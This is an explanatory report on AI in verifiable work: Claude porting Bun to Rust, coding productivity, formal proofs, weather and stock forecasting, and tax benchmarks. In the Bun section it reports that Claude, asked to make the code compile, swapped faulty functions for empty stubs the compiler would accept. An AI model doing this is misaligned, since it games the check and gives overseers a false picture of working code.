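The largest job described in detail so far, the translation of Bun into the programming language Rust, had unusually good tests. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and it kept crashing and leaking memory. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such faults, so moving to Rust would replace careful reading with a stricter automatic checker. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes how Anthropic's Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released.

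Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and had it write a guide. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated the 1,448 files in parallel, with two other copies reviewing each change. None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the copies to fix. Once the program ran, the copies worked on failing tests instead. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

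When Sumner asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced functions that contained errors with stubs, empty stand-ins that do nothing but that the compiler accepts. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and says the behavior stopped within hours. The reviewing copies saw only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to find out how it was wrong. They caught faults that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have made the program free the same piece of memory twice.

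Because Bun's team had written the tests in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, the same tests could check both the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, the tests made about 1.39 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new code when every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that Claude had not skipped or deleted any.

Nineteen new faults still got through, and the team has since fixed them. In one, a line of code both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added and a feature for web developers broke. Sumner also counts 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version but are not in the Rust version. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that the work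 would have taken three engineers a year by hand.

The new version is in wide use. Willison (2026), a programmer who did not work on it, searched the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust files, the first of which were parts of Bun.

### More code, and how much more software?

Bun was one project with one very experienced engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary work, following 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so He and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what a typical firm would see.

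The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, and the developers who used AI most were already productive before they started. The researchers therefore compared each developer with the same person before using AI, and with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. By their preferred estimate, AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

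The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and most of the extra pull requests added features or fixed bugs, which suggests that people weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. The gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories it was 12%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the number of follow-up fixes. This is good news for AI-written code, but developers only reverse a change when somebody notices a fault. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's pull requests roughly tripled, while its number of reviewers grew by only half.

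Public AI projects also had less human review of code that appeared to be AI-written. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific AI users account for it.

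Pull requests measure activity, which may not lead to more software reaching users. In a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases, the finished versions that developers offer to users, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Before a release, somebody has to review the changes, combine them and decide whether the product is ready. These steps have no test suite, so the argument about checkable work would predict slower progress there, although more programs competing for the same users could also explain why downloads lagged.

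### From tests toward proof

Programmers can go beyond testing and mathematically prove that a program behaves as specified, but this has taken a lot of labor. Verifying the most famous example, the operating system core seL4, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years.

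On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The work started from fuzzing, which looks for crashes by feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. Even heavy fuzzing tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An input of just eight bytes, or about eight characters, has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

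The project turned each existing fuzz test into an exact statement and proved it. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 places where a fuzz test enters a library, and they apply to a mathematical model of one kind of chip running Linux. Claude wrote them for Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, and they run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

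The proofs also exposed errors, since nobody can prove that a program never crashes if it sometimes does. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that some had gone undetected for years. Google's fuzzing project had been testing those libraries automatically and continuously, so the result shows that even thorough testing can miss many errors.

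A proof establishes only the property it states. The shop's faulty function, which returns $55 instead of $60, would pass a proof that it never crashes. Before anyone can prove that a program gives the right answers, someone must write down exactly what those answers are. Engineers did this decades ago for zlib, which compresses data, in a public standard, and Claude proved that the version in the Linux kernel conforms to it. Most software has no such document. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they benefit if that part still needs people. Keles (2026), who is enthusiastic about verification, raises a similar worry in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. He expects people to build much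 of their technology around verifiable components, but hearing that a system is formally verified gives him little confidence, because verified systems can still have bugs.

### Deciding what to build

*The Novelty Bottleneck*, a March 2026 paper by Jacky Liang, presents a small mathematical model of this limit. In the model, a task consists of many decisions. Some are routine, meaning an AI can guess what the person wants, and the rest are novel, meaning the person has to state it. The person also spends effort inspecting the work and correcting mistakes. All three kinds of effort grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

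In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of the decisions in a task are novel. The AI gets 95% of the routine decisions right and 30% of the novel ones. Liang counts stating one decision as one unit of effort, inspecting one as 0.05, and correcting one mistake as 2. For 1,000 decisions, the person spends 300 units stating what is wanted and 50 inspecting. The AI makes about 245 mistakes, which take another 490 units to correct, for a total of 840. If a perfect checker did all the inspecting and let the AI correct its own mistakes, only the first 300 units would remain. That is a little over a third of the total, and it would double for a task twice as large.

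Checking shortens the work, but knowing that an output is wrong does not reveal which output the person had in mind. Liang is not fully consistent about how much effort remains. Under another formula in the paper, a perfect checker also removes 80% of the effort on novel decisions, which would leave about 80 units in the same example. The difference depends on where the tests come from. An AI can guess repeatedly until a test passes, but someone must first put the wanted answer into the test, which also takes effort.

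The claim that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task comes from the model's assumptions, as Liang acknowledges, so the simulations can't confirm it. The claim would be false if one instruction could settle many decisions, or if an AI learned a person's preferences during the task and needed to ask fewer questions over time. Liang thinks the second is the most likely way for the model to be wrong.

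The Bun port comes close to the extreme case in which one instruction settles nearly everything. The old program already contained the answer to almost every question about how the new one should behave, and more than a million comparisons could confirm each answer. Very little of the port was novel in Liang's sense, which helps explain why one engineer could supervise 64 copies of Claude. The model predicts much smaller savings for a product that does not exist yet, even with the same AI. It also fits an early-2025 METR trial in which experienced developers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI, perhaps because the AI could not guess much of what they knew about those projects. The tools have improved a great deal since then.

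Sumner still had to choose Rust over C++ or stricter house rules for Zig, and to decide that the new program should copy the old one's structure before anyone tried to improve it. Bun's tests couldn't guide those choices, because a good program in any of the three languages would have passed them.

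## Weather and share prices: when past data predict future data

Anyone can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome, so nobody has to write a test for it. Tomorrow's thermometer readings will show how accurate today's temperature forecast was, and tomorrow's closing price will show how accurate a share price forecast was. In training, developers don't have to wait, because both fields have decades of digital records. They can give a model the data up to some day in 1995, have it predict the next day's, and score the answer at once.

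Predictions of weather and share prices are about equally easy to check. The two fields differ in how well past data predict future data, so comparing them is a good test of that property. In mathematics, a computer can generate new theorems to prove, but there is only one atmosphere and one stock market, and nobody can rerun either from a chosen starting point.

### Learning from reconstructed weather

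Weather stations, balloons and satellites have never measured the whole atmosphere at once. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) fills the gaps with a physics-based model, simulating the weather of each past day and adjusting the simulation to fit that day's measurements. The resulting record, ERA5, covers the globe with grid points about 28 kilometers apart, and most AI weather models learn from it.

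*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the center's AI models learns. Given the state of the atmosphere at 6 a.m. and noon, for example, the model predicts the state at 6 p.m. Training compares the prediction with the record and adjusts the model to reduce the error. This stage used data from 1979 to 2022, a period containing about 64,000 six-hour steps. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the new starting point, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Small errors build up over these steps, so a second stage trains the model on forecasts that start from its own predictions, up to three days ahead. The trained model produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single chip.

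The choice of score affects what the model learns. Suppose a cold front will arrive either just before or just after noon, so the noon temperature is equally likely to be 10°C or 20°C. A forecast of 15°C is wrong by 5 degrees either way, so its average squared error is 25. A forecast of 10°C is right half the time and wrong by 10 degrees the other half, so its average squared error is 50. Training on squared error therefore favors 15°C, a temperature that will not occur, and the same effect blurs storms across a whole map.

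In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson explain how ECMWF got around this. Its second AI model produces an ensemble, a set of about 50 different forecasts, and is trained to lower a score called the continuous ranked probability score. The score is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two forecasts picked at random from the ensemble. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to turn out to be 10°C or 20°C. If half the forecasts are 10°C and half are 20°C, their average distance from the outcome is 5 degrees, and two random picks also differ by 5 degrees on average, so the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. An ensemble in which every forecast is 15°C scores 5. The model therefore does best when its forecasts are spread as widely as the real possibilities.

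### AI and physics side by side

In 2025, the European weather center ECMWF began issuing regular forecasts from AI models alongside those from its older system, which calculates the weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. According to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, the AI forecasts' errors were typically 5% to 15% smaller for most variables up to about two weeks ahead. For rain, an AI forecast was about as accurate as a physics-based one made half a day to a day later.

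The evidence is mixed for wind near the ground. ECMWF's member states judged the AI better, especially over Europe. But Lang and Magnusson found the physics-based ensemble better when they compared both with measurements from weather stations, and *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found it substantially better at every forecast length. The physics-based system also uses a finer grid, with points 9 kilometers apart compared with 31 for the AI. The AI still depends on the physics-based system for the record it trains on and the starting state of each forecast.

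The AI lead is larger for the paths of tropical cyclones, which Americans call hurricanes. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model on storms from 2023 and 2024. The model's five-day forecasts missed the storm's true position by 230 kilometers on average, compared with 370 kilometers for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, by September 2026, the model's track forecasts had also been more accurate that year than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. The center's forecasters use the model as one of their sources.

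AI and physics-based forecasts both become less accurate the further ahead they go, because the atmosphere is chaotic. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a forecast has lost most of the information in its starting state after about two weeks. From the second week to the sixth, the center's new AI model only matches the physics-based one.

### Storms stronger than any in the record

A model that learns from past weather might fail when the weather does something new. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by training three versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained the first on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For the second, they removed every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. For the third, they kept the strong storms but removed the same amount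 of data at random. They then tested the versions on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category.

All three versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, and the version without strong storms still got the storms' paths right. But it could not forecast their strength. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. The version with random deletions did about as well as the full one, so having less data did not cause the failure.

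Two further versions were trained without strong storms from one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They still forecast much of the strengthening in that ocean, evidently because they had learned it from storms elsewhere. Winter storms with equally low pressure, which draw their energy from a different process, were in the training data all along but did not help in the same way.

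In April 2024, a storm in Dubai brought 60 millimeters of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometers wide. The training record for that area had never shown more than 33, yet two of three AI models forecast more than 50 millimeters five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that the training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. They found no sign that the models had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms. They did not retrain the models without the distant storms because it would have cost too much, so this evidence is less direct than the removal experiment.

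Air and water obey the same laws in the Pacific as in the Atlantic, and in 2026 as in 1979, so data from places where a kind of event has happened can make up for a short record in a place where it has not. Where the data contain no comparable event from anywhere, physics-based models keep an advantage. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared forecasts of local heat, cold and wind records in 2018 and 2020. The AI models were better on ordinary weather, with one exception, but the physics-based model was better on the records, and the AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the old record was broken.

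Those AI models are now several years old. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Google model forecast position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 cyclones scored from 2025, though its peak winds were still too weak. This is partly because the ERA5 data, which use a coarse grid, understate peak winds. Alet and colleagues added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to their model's training data, and the model then forecast maximum winds more accurately than a specialized American hurricane model.

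### Why known patterns in share prices disappear

Unlike the weather, share prices react to forecasts. Suppose a share costs $100 and a well-known pattern implies that it will cost $103 next Monday. Traders who know the pattern buy now, pushing the price up close to $103, so little or no rise is left by Monday. A model can still learn the old pattern from historical data, but the pattern no longer predicts future prices.

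Share returns can remain partly predictable. Investors demand a higher average return for holding riskier shares, so trading doesn't remove the difference, and a model can learn which shares are riskier. Other patterns may last because they are too weak to cover the cost of trading on them.

In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) measured how well machine learning could predict share returns. They used R-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to that of a simple benchmark, such as always forecasting the average past return. A perfect forecast would score 100%, and one that only matched the benchmark would score 0%. The asset manager Mirova summarizes the results for monthly returns on individual shares. An ordinary linear model with more than 900 predictors scored below zero because it had fitted chance patterns in the old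 data. Linear models that limit the influence of weak predictors reached about 0.26%. The best methods, decision trees and neural networks, reached 0.33% to 0.40%.

For a well-scaled forecast, R-squared is the square of the correlation between forecast and outcome, so an R-squared of 0.004 means a correlation of about 0.063, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. If a share's monthly return typically differs from its average by 10 percentage points, such a forecast reduces the typical error to 9.98 points. If forecasts and returns both follow bell curves centered on zero, the forecast gets the direction right about 52% of the time.

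By comparison, five-day temperature forecasts in an example from *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) had a typical error of 0.47 times the temperature's normal variability. Squaring 0.47 gives 0.22, so these forecasts account for roughly 78% of the variation. The 78% and 0.4% figures are not identical measures, but the gap between them is far too large for that to matter.

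A 52% success rate can still be profitable. An investor who made 1,000 independent bets at those odds would have about an 89% chance of winning more than half. Real shares rise and fall together, which lowers that chance, but Gu and colleagues still report large gains for investors, in some cases twice the performance of leading older methods. Large investors therefore have good reason to use AI, although it can't approach the accuracy it has reached with weather.

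Newer kinds of model have made little difference. *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026) tested eight models on daily returns, including transformers, the design behind today's language models. The best average correlation between predicted and actual returns was 0.0106, an R-squared of about 0.01%. Daily returns are noisier than monthly ones, so this doesn't mean that forecasting has become worse. Over three years of trading, only three of the eight models earned more than buying and holding the shares. The best returned 11.0% a year on average, against 2.6% for buying and holding, while two models of one older type lost about 5% a year.

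### Noise and distribution shift

A model can forecast badly because of noise or because of distribution shift, and the remedies differ. Noise is the part of the outcome that the available data do not determine. Next month's share prices will depend on news that hasn't happened yet, and the weather three weeks from now depends on disturbances too small to measure today. More data from the same source help a model estimate a weak pattern but do not reduce the noise around it.

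With distribution shift, there is a pattern to learn but the model has learned an outdated one, so new data can help. This happened at ECMWF in 2026, when it upgraded the physics-based system that gives its AI models their starting state. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, report that the existing AI model's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% in tests with the new input. The upgrade had changed how the data described the same weather. The team trained the model further on about half a year of data in the new form, which removed the increase in error almost everywhere. A small increase remained in the Arctic, probably because the new data included little winter sea ice.

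Repairing a model takes much longer when the signal is weak. A correlation measured over n months typically misses the true value by about 1/√n through chance alone. To tell a correlation of 0.063 from zero with reasonable confidence, this error should be no more than half the correlation, which requires about 1,000 months, or 83 years, of data. Researchers shorten the wait by pooling thousands of shares, but shares move together, so a thousand of them provide much less than a thousand times the information. Share prices combine weak signals with changing patterns, so if traders remove a pattern within five years, the evidence that it has gone may come too late to be useful.

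### A test by date

Anyone with dated records can check how stable a field is by training two models. The first is trained on records up to, say, the end of 2018 and scored on its forecasts for the years after that. The second is trained on a random selection of the same size, drawn from all years, and scored on the rest. If the two scores are similar and good, the past predicts the future well. If the second model scores much better, either the patterns have changed or the random test was too easy. Two poor scores suggest that the data are noisy or leave out something important.

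A random split often makes the test too easy because it puts closely related data in both the training and test sets. A model trained on Monday's and Wednesday's weather can easily predict Tuesday's. With shares, a model trained on half the companies in March 2020, when markets crashed, can give low forecasts for the other half if anything in the data identifies the month, which is information no investor had in February. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) makes a similar point about extremes, since a random split can put equally violent storms in both sets and so never test whether a model can handle a stronger one.

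Good studies go further than a single cut-off date. Alet and colleagues fixed the design of their cyclone model using storms from 2022, then tested it on 2023 to 2025, retraining it before each test year on data up to the end of the previous one. A forecaster would use the model this way, and retraining lets it adjust to any shift in the data. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) likewise moves a training window forward through monthly data from 1927 to 2020. ECMWF could not strictly train on the past and test on the future for its six-week forecasts, because the rare events that matter at that range come only a few times a year. Instead, it held back five whole years, 2007 to 2011, and trained on the years before and after. That gives enough events to score but can't reveal a change over time, so the center's live forecasts since July 2025 are a useful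 second check.

The same test would work for tax returns from before and after a change in the rates, or for court decisions, but only if people don't use the later years repeatedly to choose among models. Suppose an analyst makes up 100 worthless rules for forecasting a share index and scores each on the same ten years of monthly returns. Each rule will typically show a correlation of about 0.09, positive or negative, and the best of the 100 will usually show more than 0.2. That is over three times the correlation of the genuine signal that Gu and colleagues found, so an analyst who trusts the scores will pick the worthless rule over the genuine signal.

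Each of those scores is calculated exactly, but the false acceptance still happens because the scores fail Wei's condition of low noise. A share price is an accurate record of what happened but weak evidence of whether the forecast was good, so a model trained against it learns mostly from luck.

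## Tax: written rules that change every year

Tax looks like an ideal target for AI because governments publish the rules and, once a taxpayer has gathered all the facts, those rules lead to one amount of tax. The rules are also closer to computer code than most law is, because tax authorities turn the statutes into forms with line-by-line instructions for ordinary people, and many of the lines are small calculations.

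Correct answers are harder to get because, as Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) point out in *TaxCalcBench*, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't work out each person's correct return in advance. Every company that sells tax software has to translate the English instructions into code, and only about a dozen such programs have ever existed. The federal and state rules run to more than 75,000 pages and depend heavily on one another, so a single fact about filing status, such as whether a married couple files jointly, affects thousands of later calculations. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) report in *Law And Order* that Direct File, a free filing system the IRS built for simpler returns, took more than two years and cost $16 million.

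### One rule as a program

Americans can deduct medical expenses from their taxable income, but only the part above 7.5% of their adjusted gross income, which is total income minus certain adjustments. Take someone with an adjusted gross income of $80,000 and medical expenses of $9,000. The floor is 7.5% of $80,000, or $6,000, so the deduction is $9,000 − $6,000 = $3,000. In code, the rule takes one line:

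deduction = max(0, expenses − 0.075 × income)

The "max" keeps the deduction from going negative when expenses are below the floor. Without it, someone with the same income and $4,000 of expenses would get a deduction of −$2,000 instead of zero.

The same line of code can also check an AI model's answers. A computer can run it on any income and expenses, including those of made-up taxpayers, and compare the result with the figure the model entered on the form. If the model used the 10% floor that applied to most taxpayers from 2013 to 2016, it would enter $1,000, and the computer would reject the answer.

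A tax return is a network of lines that depend on one another. In the 26 federal and state forms that Han and colleagues studied, some lines come at the end of a chain of 30 steps. Small error rates compound along these chains, so a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will get through 20 steps without a mistake only about 67% of the time.

### How well models prepare returns

In July 2025, Bock and colleagues gave four AI models the complete data for 51 fairly simple federal returns, so the models didn't have to collect documents or question anyone. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32.35% of the returns right, matching the expected amount on every graded line.

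Many of the errors were tiny. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 taxed the first $16,550 at 10% and the remaining $9,450 at 12%, which gives $2,789. The IRS requires people with less than $100,000 of taxable income to look the tax up in a table instead. For incomes from $26,000 to $26,050, the table lists $2,792, the tax on the midpoint of that range. When the researchers allowed errors of up to $5 a line, Gemini's score rose to 51.96%.

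Other errors were more serious. Models miscalculated, and they misjudged who qualified for credits with complicated conditions. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the 2024 federal poverty level, $15,060, but the 2024 form called for the previous year's figure, $14,580. The mistake carried through to later lines.

*TaxLab*, a benchmark that Columbia University's DAPLab built in 2026, is closer to a tax preparer's job. A model receives an empty return, a library of IRS guidance and only some of the taxpayer's facts. It has to get the rest by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked. On 55 invented cases, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, filing 64.0% of the returns without an error in any field that a certified public accountant (CPA) had marked as important.

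Stronger models made most of their remaining errors on a few topics. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical deduction was 5.2 times its average, even though the calculation is only a multiplication and a subtraction. The hard part is probably determining the expenses. If an insurer had paid back $2,000 of the $9,000 in the example, the deduction would be $1,000, but a model that didn't ask about reimbursement would do the arithmetic correctly and still answer $3,000.

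Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), last updated in September, tests research instead of form-filling. It has 193 questions, mostly about corporate tax, and a model can search the web, look up statutes and read documents before answering. No program can score such an answer, so tax professionals wrote a rubric for each question, with an average of about 24 explicit criteria, and another AI model judges whether the answer meets them. An answer that misses an essential criterion scores zero for the whole question, and one that misses a minor criterion loses some of the points.

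Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 77.64% of the possible credit, but it met every criterion on only 49.22% of the questions. On one published question, which compared tax credits in New York and California, 12 of 18 models scored zero. Eleven of those failed on the same point, how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one business. The rubrics may favor long answers, which have more chances to include a required point. The three highest-scoring models wrote the longest answers, averaging more than 2,300 words, while the experts' answers averaged 601.

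| Test | What the model had to do | Best score with everything right | Best score on a looser measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bock and colleagues, July 2025 | Compute a return from complete data | 32.35% | 81.22% of lines right |
| DAPLab, 2026 | Question a simulated taxpayer and complete the return | 64.0% | 91.9% of key fields right |
| Vals AI, September 2026 | Research a tax question and write an answer | 49.22% | 77.64% with partial credit |

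These scores aren't comparable because the tasks, models, graders and pass marks all differ, so the rise from 32% to 64% doesn't measure a year of progress. Han and colleagues come closer to measuring that by giving newer models TaxCalcBench returns for tax year 2025. Working alone, GPT-6 got 38% of returns completely right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 40%, not far above the best score of July 2025, although the returns were for a different year. Web search raised these scores to 66% and 64%.

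### Programs in place of answers

The same models did far better when they wrote a program to compute the returns. Han and colleagues extracted every line, which they call a cell, from the tax forms and created an empty function for each. A language model then wrote the functions in the proof language Lean, following the official instructions. The researchers ran the program on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program that people wrote by hand, and compared the results cell by cell. When a cell was wrong, the model rewrote its function. After these repairs, the researchers froze the program and tested it on the TaxCalcBench returns, which it had not been run on before.

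GPT-6's program got 95% of the 2025 returns completely right on the first attempt and 100% after repairs. Translating the instructions into code is hard, but it has to be done correctly only once, whereas a model that computes each return from scratch can make a mistake at any step of every return.

Repairs did not always help. GPT-6's first program for tax year 2024 was already perfect, and an alternative repair method, in which the model debugged the whole program at once, lowered its score to 86.3%. No program written by Qwen 3.6 8B, a small model, got a single return right.

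A perfect score on 51 returns also leaves parts of the program untested. Tax rules often branch, as the medical deduction does depending on whether expenses are above or below the floor. The sample returns used to guide the repairs tested 44% of the branches, and the final test covered about 73%. If every test taxpayer had expenses above the floor, a program without the "max" would be wrongly accepted.

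The researchers therefore took 50 cells from a program by Claude Opus 5.5 and tried to prove that each one always gives the same result as the reference version. They succeeded for 43. In six of the others, Claude's version was wrong. In the last, the reference version gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the IRS instructions specify $200,000, so a model trained against it would have been penalized for the correct answer.

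### Invented taxpayers with computed returns

To get correct returns for its test without finding real taxpayers or filling in each return by hand, TaxLab starts with 3,142 executable rules covering 63 topics in federal income tax. Each rule records the facts it depends on, the condition under which it applies, the single field it fills in and its official source, such as section 213(a) of the tax code for the medical deduction. A CPA checked every rule against its source.

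The CPA then designed 10 example cases, and a language model invented more taxpayers whose circumstances would involve many different rules. Running the rules on an invented taxpayer produced the correct return and a record of which rules had determined each field. The researchers could use these records to confirm that the 55 cases covered all 63 topics and to trace a model's error to the rule involved.

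DAPLab used the invented cases only for testing, but with the rules in place, a developer could generate thousands more for training. The taxpayers don't have to be realistic in every respect, because the rules compute the right answer for whatever facts the language model supplies.

Checking the rules takes a lot of work before developers can create the first taxpayer case. At ten minutes a rule, a figure chosen only for illustration, checking 3,142 rules would take more than 500 hours. The CPA also reviewed all 55 cases and their returns. Adding cases would take little work if developers trusted the rules enough to skip that review, but they would need to check the rules again after each change in the law.

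A mistake in a program's version of a rule is more dangerous than a mistake in a single return, because it recurs in every case that uses the rule. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, warns that a legal program can score well simply because it uses the same interpretation of the law as its grader. Bae therefore compares programs with answers from a separate source, which for US income tax was TAXSIM, a calculator from the National Bureau of Economic Research. One tax break used to shrink in steps as income rose, but TAXSIM approximates the steps with a smooth slope. Some programs written by AI models disagreed with it by $2 to $52 because they followed the statute more closely.

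Researchers can also make new cases by altering old ones. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues did this with SARA, a well-known set of tax cases. Experts had already translated its cases and statutes into Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. The researchers changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30%, changed numbers in the statutes, and reran the Prolog programs to get the exact new answers. They needed no experts to solve the new cases, though they checked the new rules and some of the cases by hand. They found signs that models had memorized parts of the original set, which inflated the models' scores. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a project on German tax law, generated its training questions automatically but relied on tax advisers to help define the 18 types of question.

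There is less evidence that training on such data works. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) used worked examples and then reinforcement learning to train a mid-sized open model to write Prolog programs for tax, airline baggage fees, housing and immigration rules. The model improved on baggage fees and some yes-or-no questions, but its accuracy on hard tax calculations stayed below 10%. A verifiable reward was evidently not enough, perhaps because the model had so few tax calculations to practice on. Only 100 of the benchmark's 6,232 tasks required an amount of tax as the answer, and the researchers held back 35 of those for the test. TaxLab's method could supply far more, but nobody has yet shown that this would raise accuracy enough.

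Dou and colleagues also examined the hard tax calculations that three stronger models got wrong every time. Arithmetic errors and misapplied thresholds caused about 13% to 22% of the failures. More often, the models encoded the taxpayer's facts wrongly or chose the wrong rule.

### When the law changes

Tax meets the condition of stable data much less well, because its rules change every year. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) reports that the IRS had to adapt its forms, instructions and programs to more than 100 changes in the tax code in 2025. Even in years with few new tax laws, inflation adjustments change the brackets and the standard deduction.

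To measure the effect of yearly changes in tax law, Bae computed the tax on 2,000 invented returns for 2013 to 2022, then recomputed it under the previous year's law. The two amounts matched to within a dollar on only 8.2% of the returns and differed by at least 1% on half of them. The typical error was $151, and it rose to $1,062 when Bae applied the 2022 law to the earlier years.

But this distribution shift comes with a published statement of the new rule, whereas nobody announces that a pattern in share prices has stopped working. For example, federal law used to limit the deduction for state and local taxes to $10,000. For 2025 the limit is $40,000, less 30% of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 can therefore deduct up to $40,000 − $15,000 = $25,000. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a model read the form's instructions and wrote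 the new rule as a few lines of code, without any past returns to learn from.

A model can find the right article of tax law and still apply the wrong year's version. French company tax fell in steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% by 2022, but the article that sets the rate kept the same number. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested eleven models on 209 questions about French tax on particular dates. The models got 3.0% right on average from memory, 2.7% when a search system supplied the current text of the law, and 98.3% when the search system also took account of the date.

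The two low scores are partly by design, because the researchers kept only questions that no model had answered from memory, and for all but one of those questions the current text no longer contained the answer. The 98.3% is the informative result, though most of the questions named the relevant article, which made the search easier. The newest document can also be the wrong one. The IRS publishes most inflation-adjusted amounts in the autumn before the year they apply to, so a December search for the latest figures will find next year's.

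Models differ in how much they need to look up. Bae had one model write programs for each tax year from 2013 to 2022 without any legal text, and the programs were exactly right on 97.0% of the returns because the model had learned the amounts for those years in training. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model that had not learned them, came within 1% of the right tax on 47.2% of the returns without any text and on 57.4% with the statute and that year's official amounts. Training can't supply the amounts for later years, so the better model would eventually have to look them up too.

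On Tax Agent Bench, where all the models could consult sources, the best score was 81.21% on questions about recent changes and comparisons between years or states, and 71.08% on questions about disputes with the tax authorities and which ruling takes precedence. Each category has only 30 questions, so three questions could account for the gap. Still, if new law were the main obstacle, one would expect the first score to be lower than the second.

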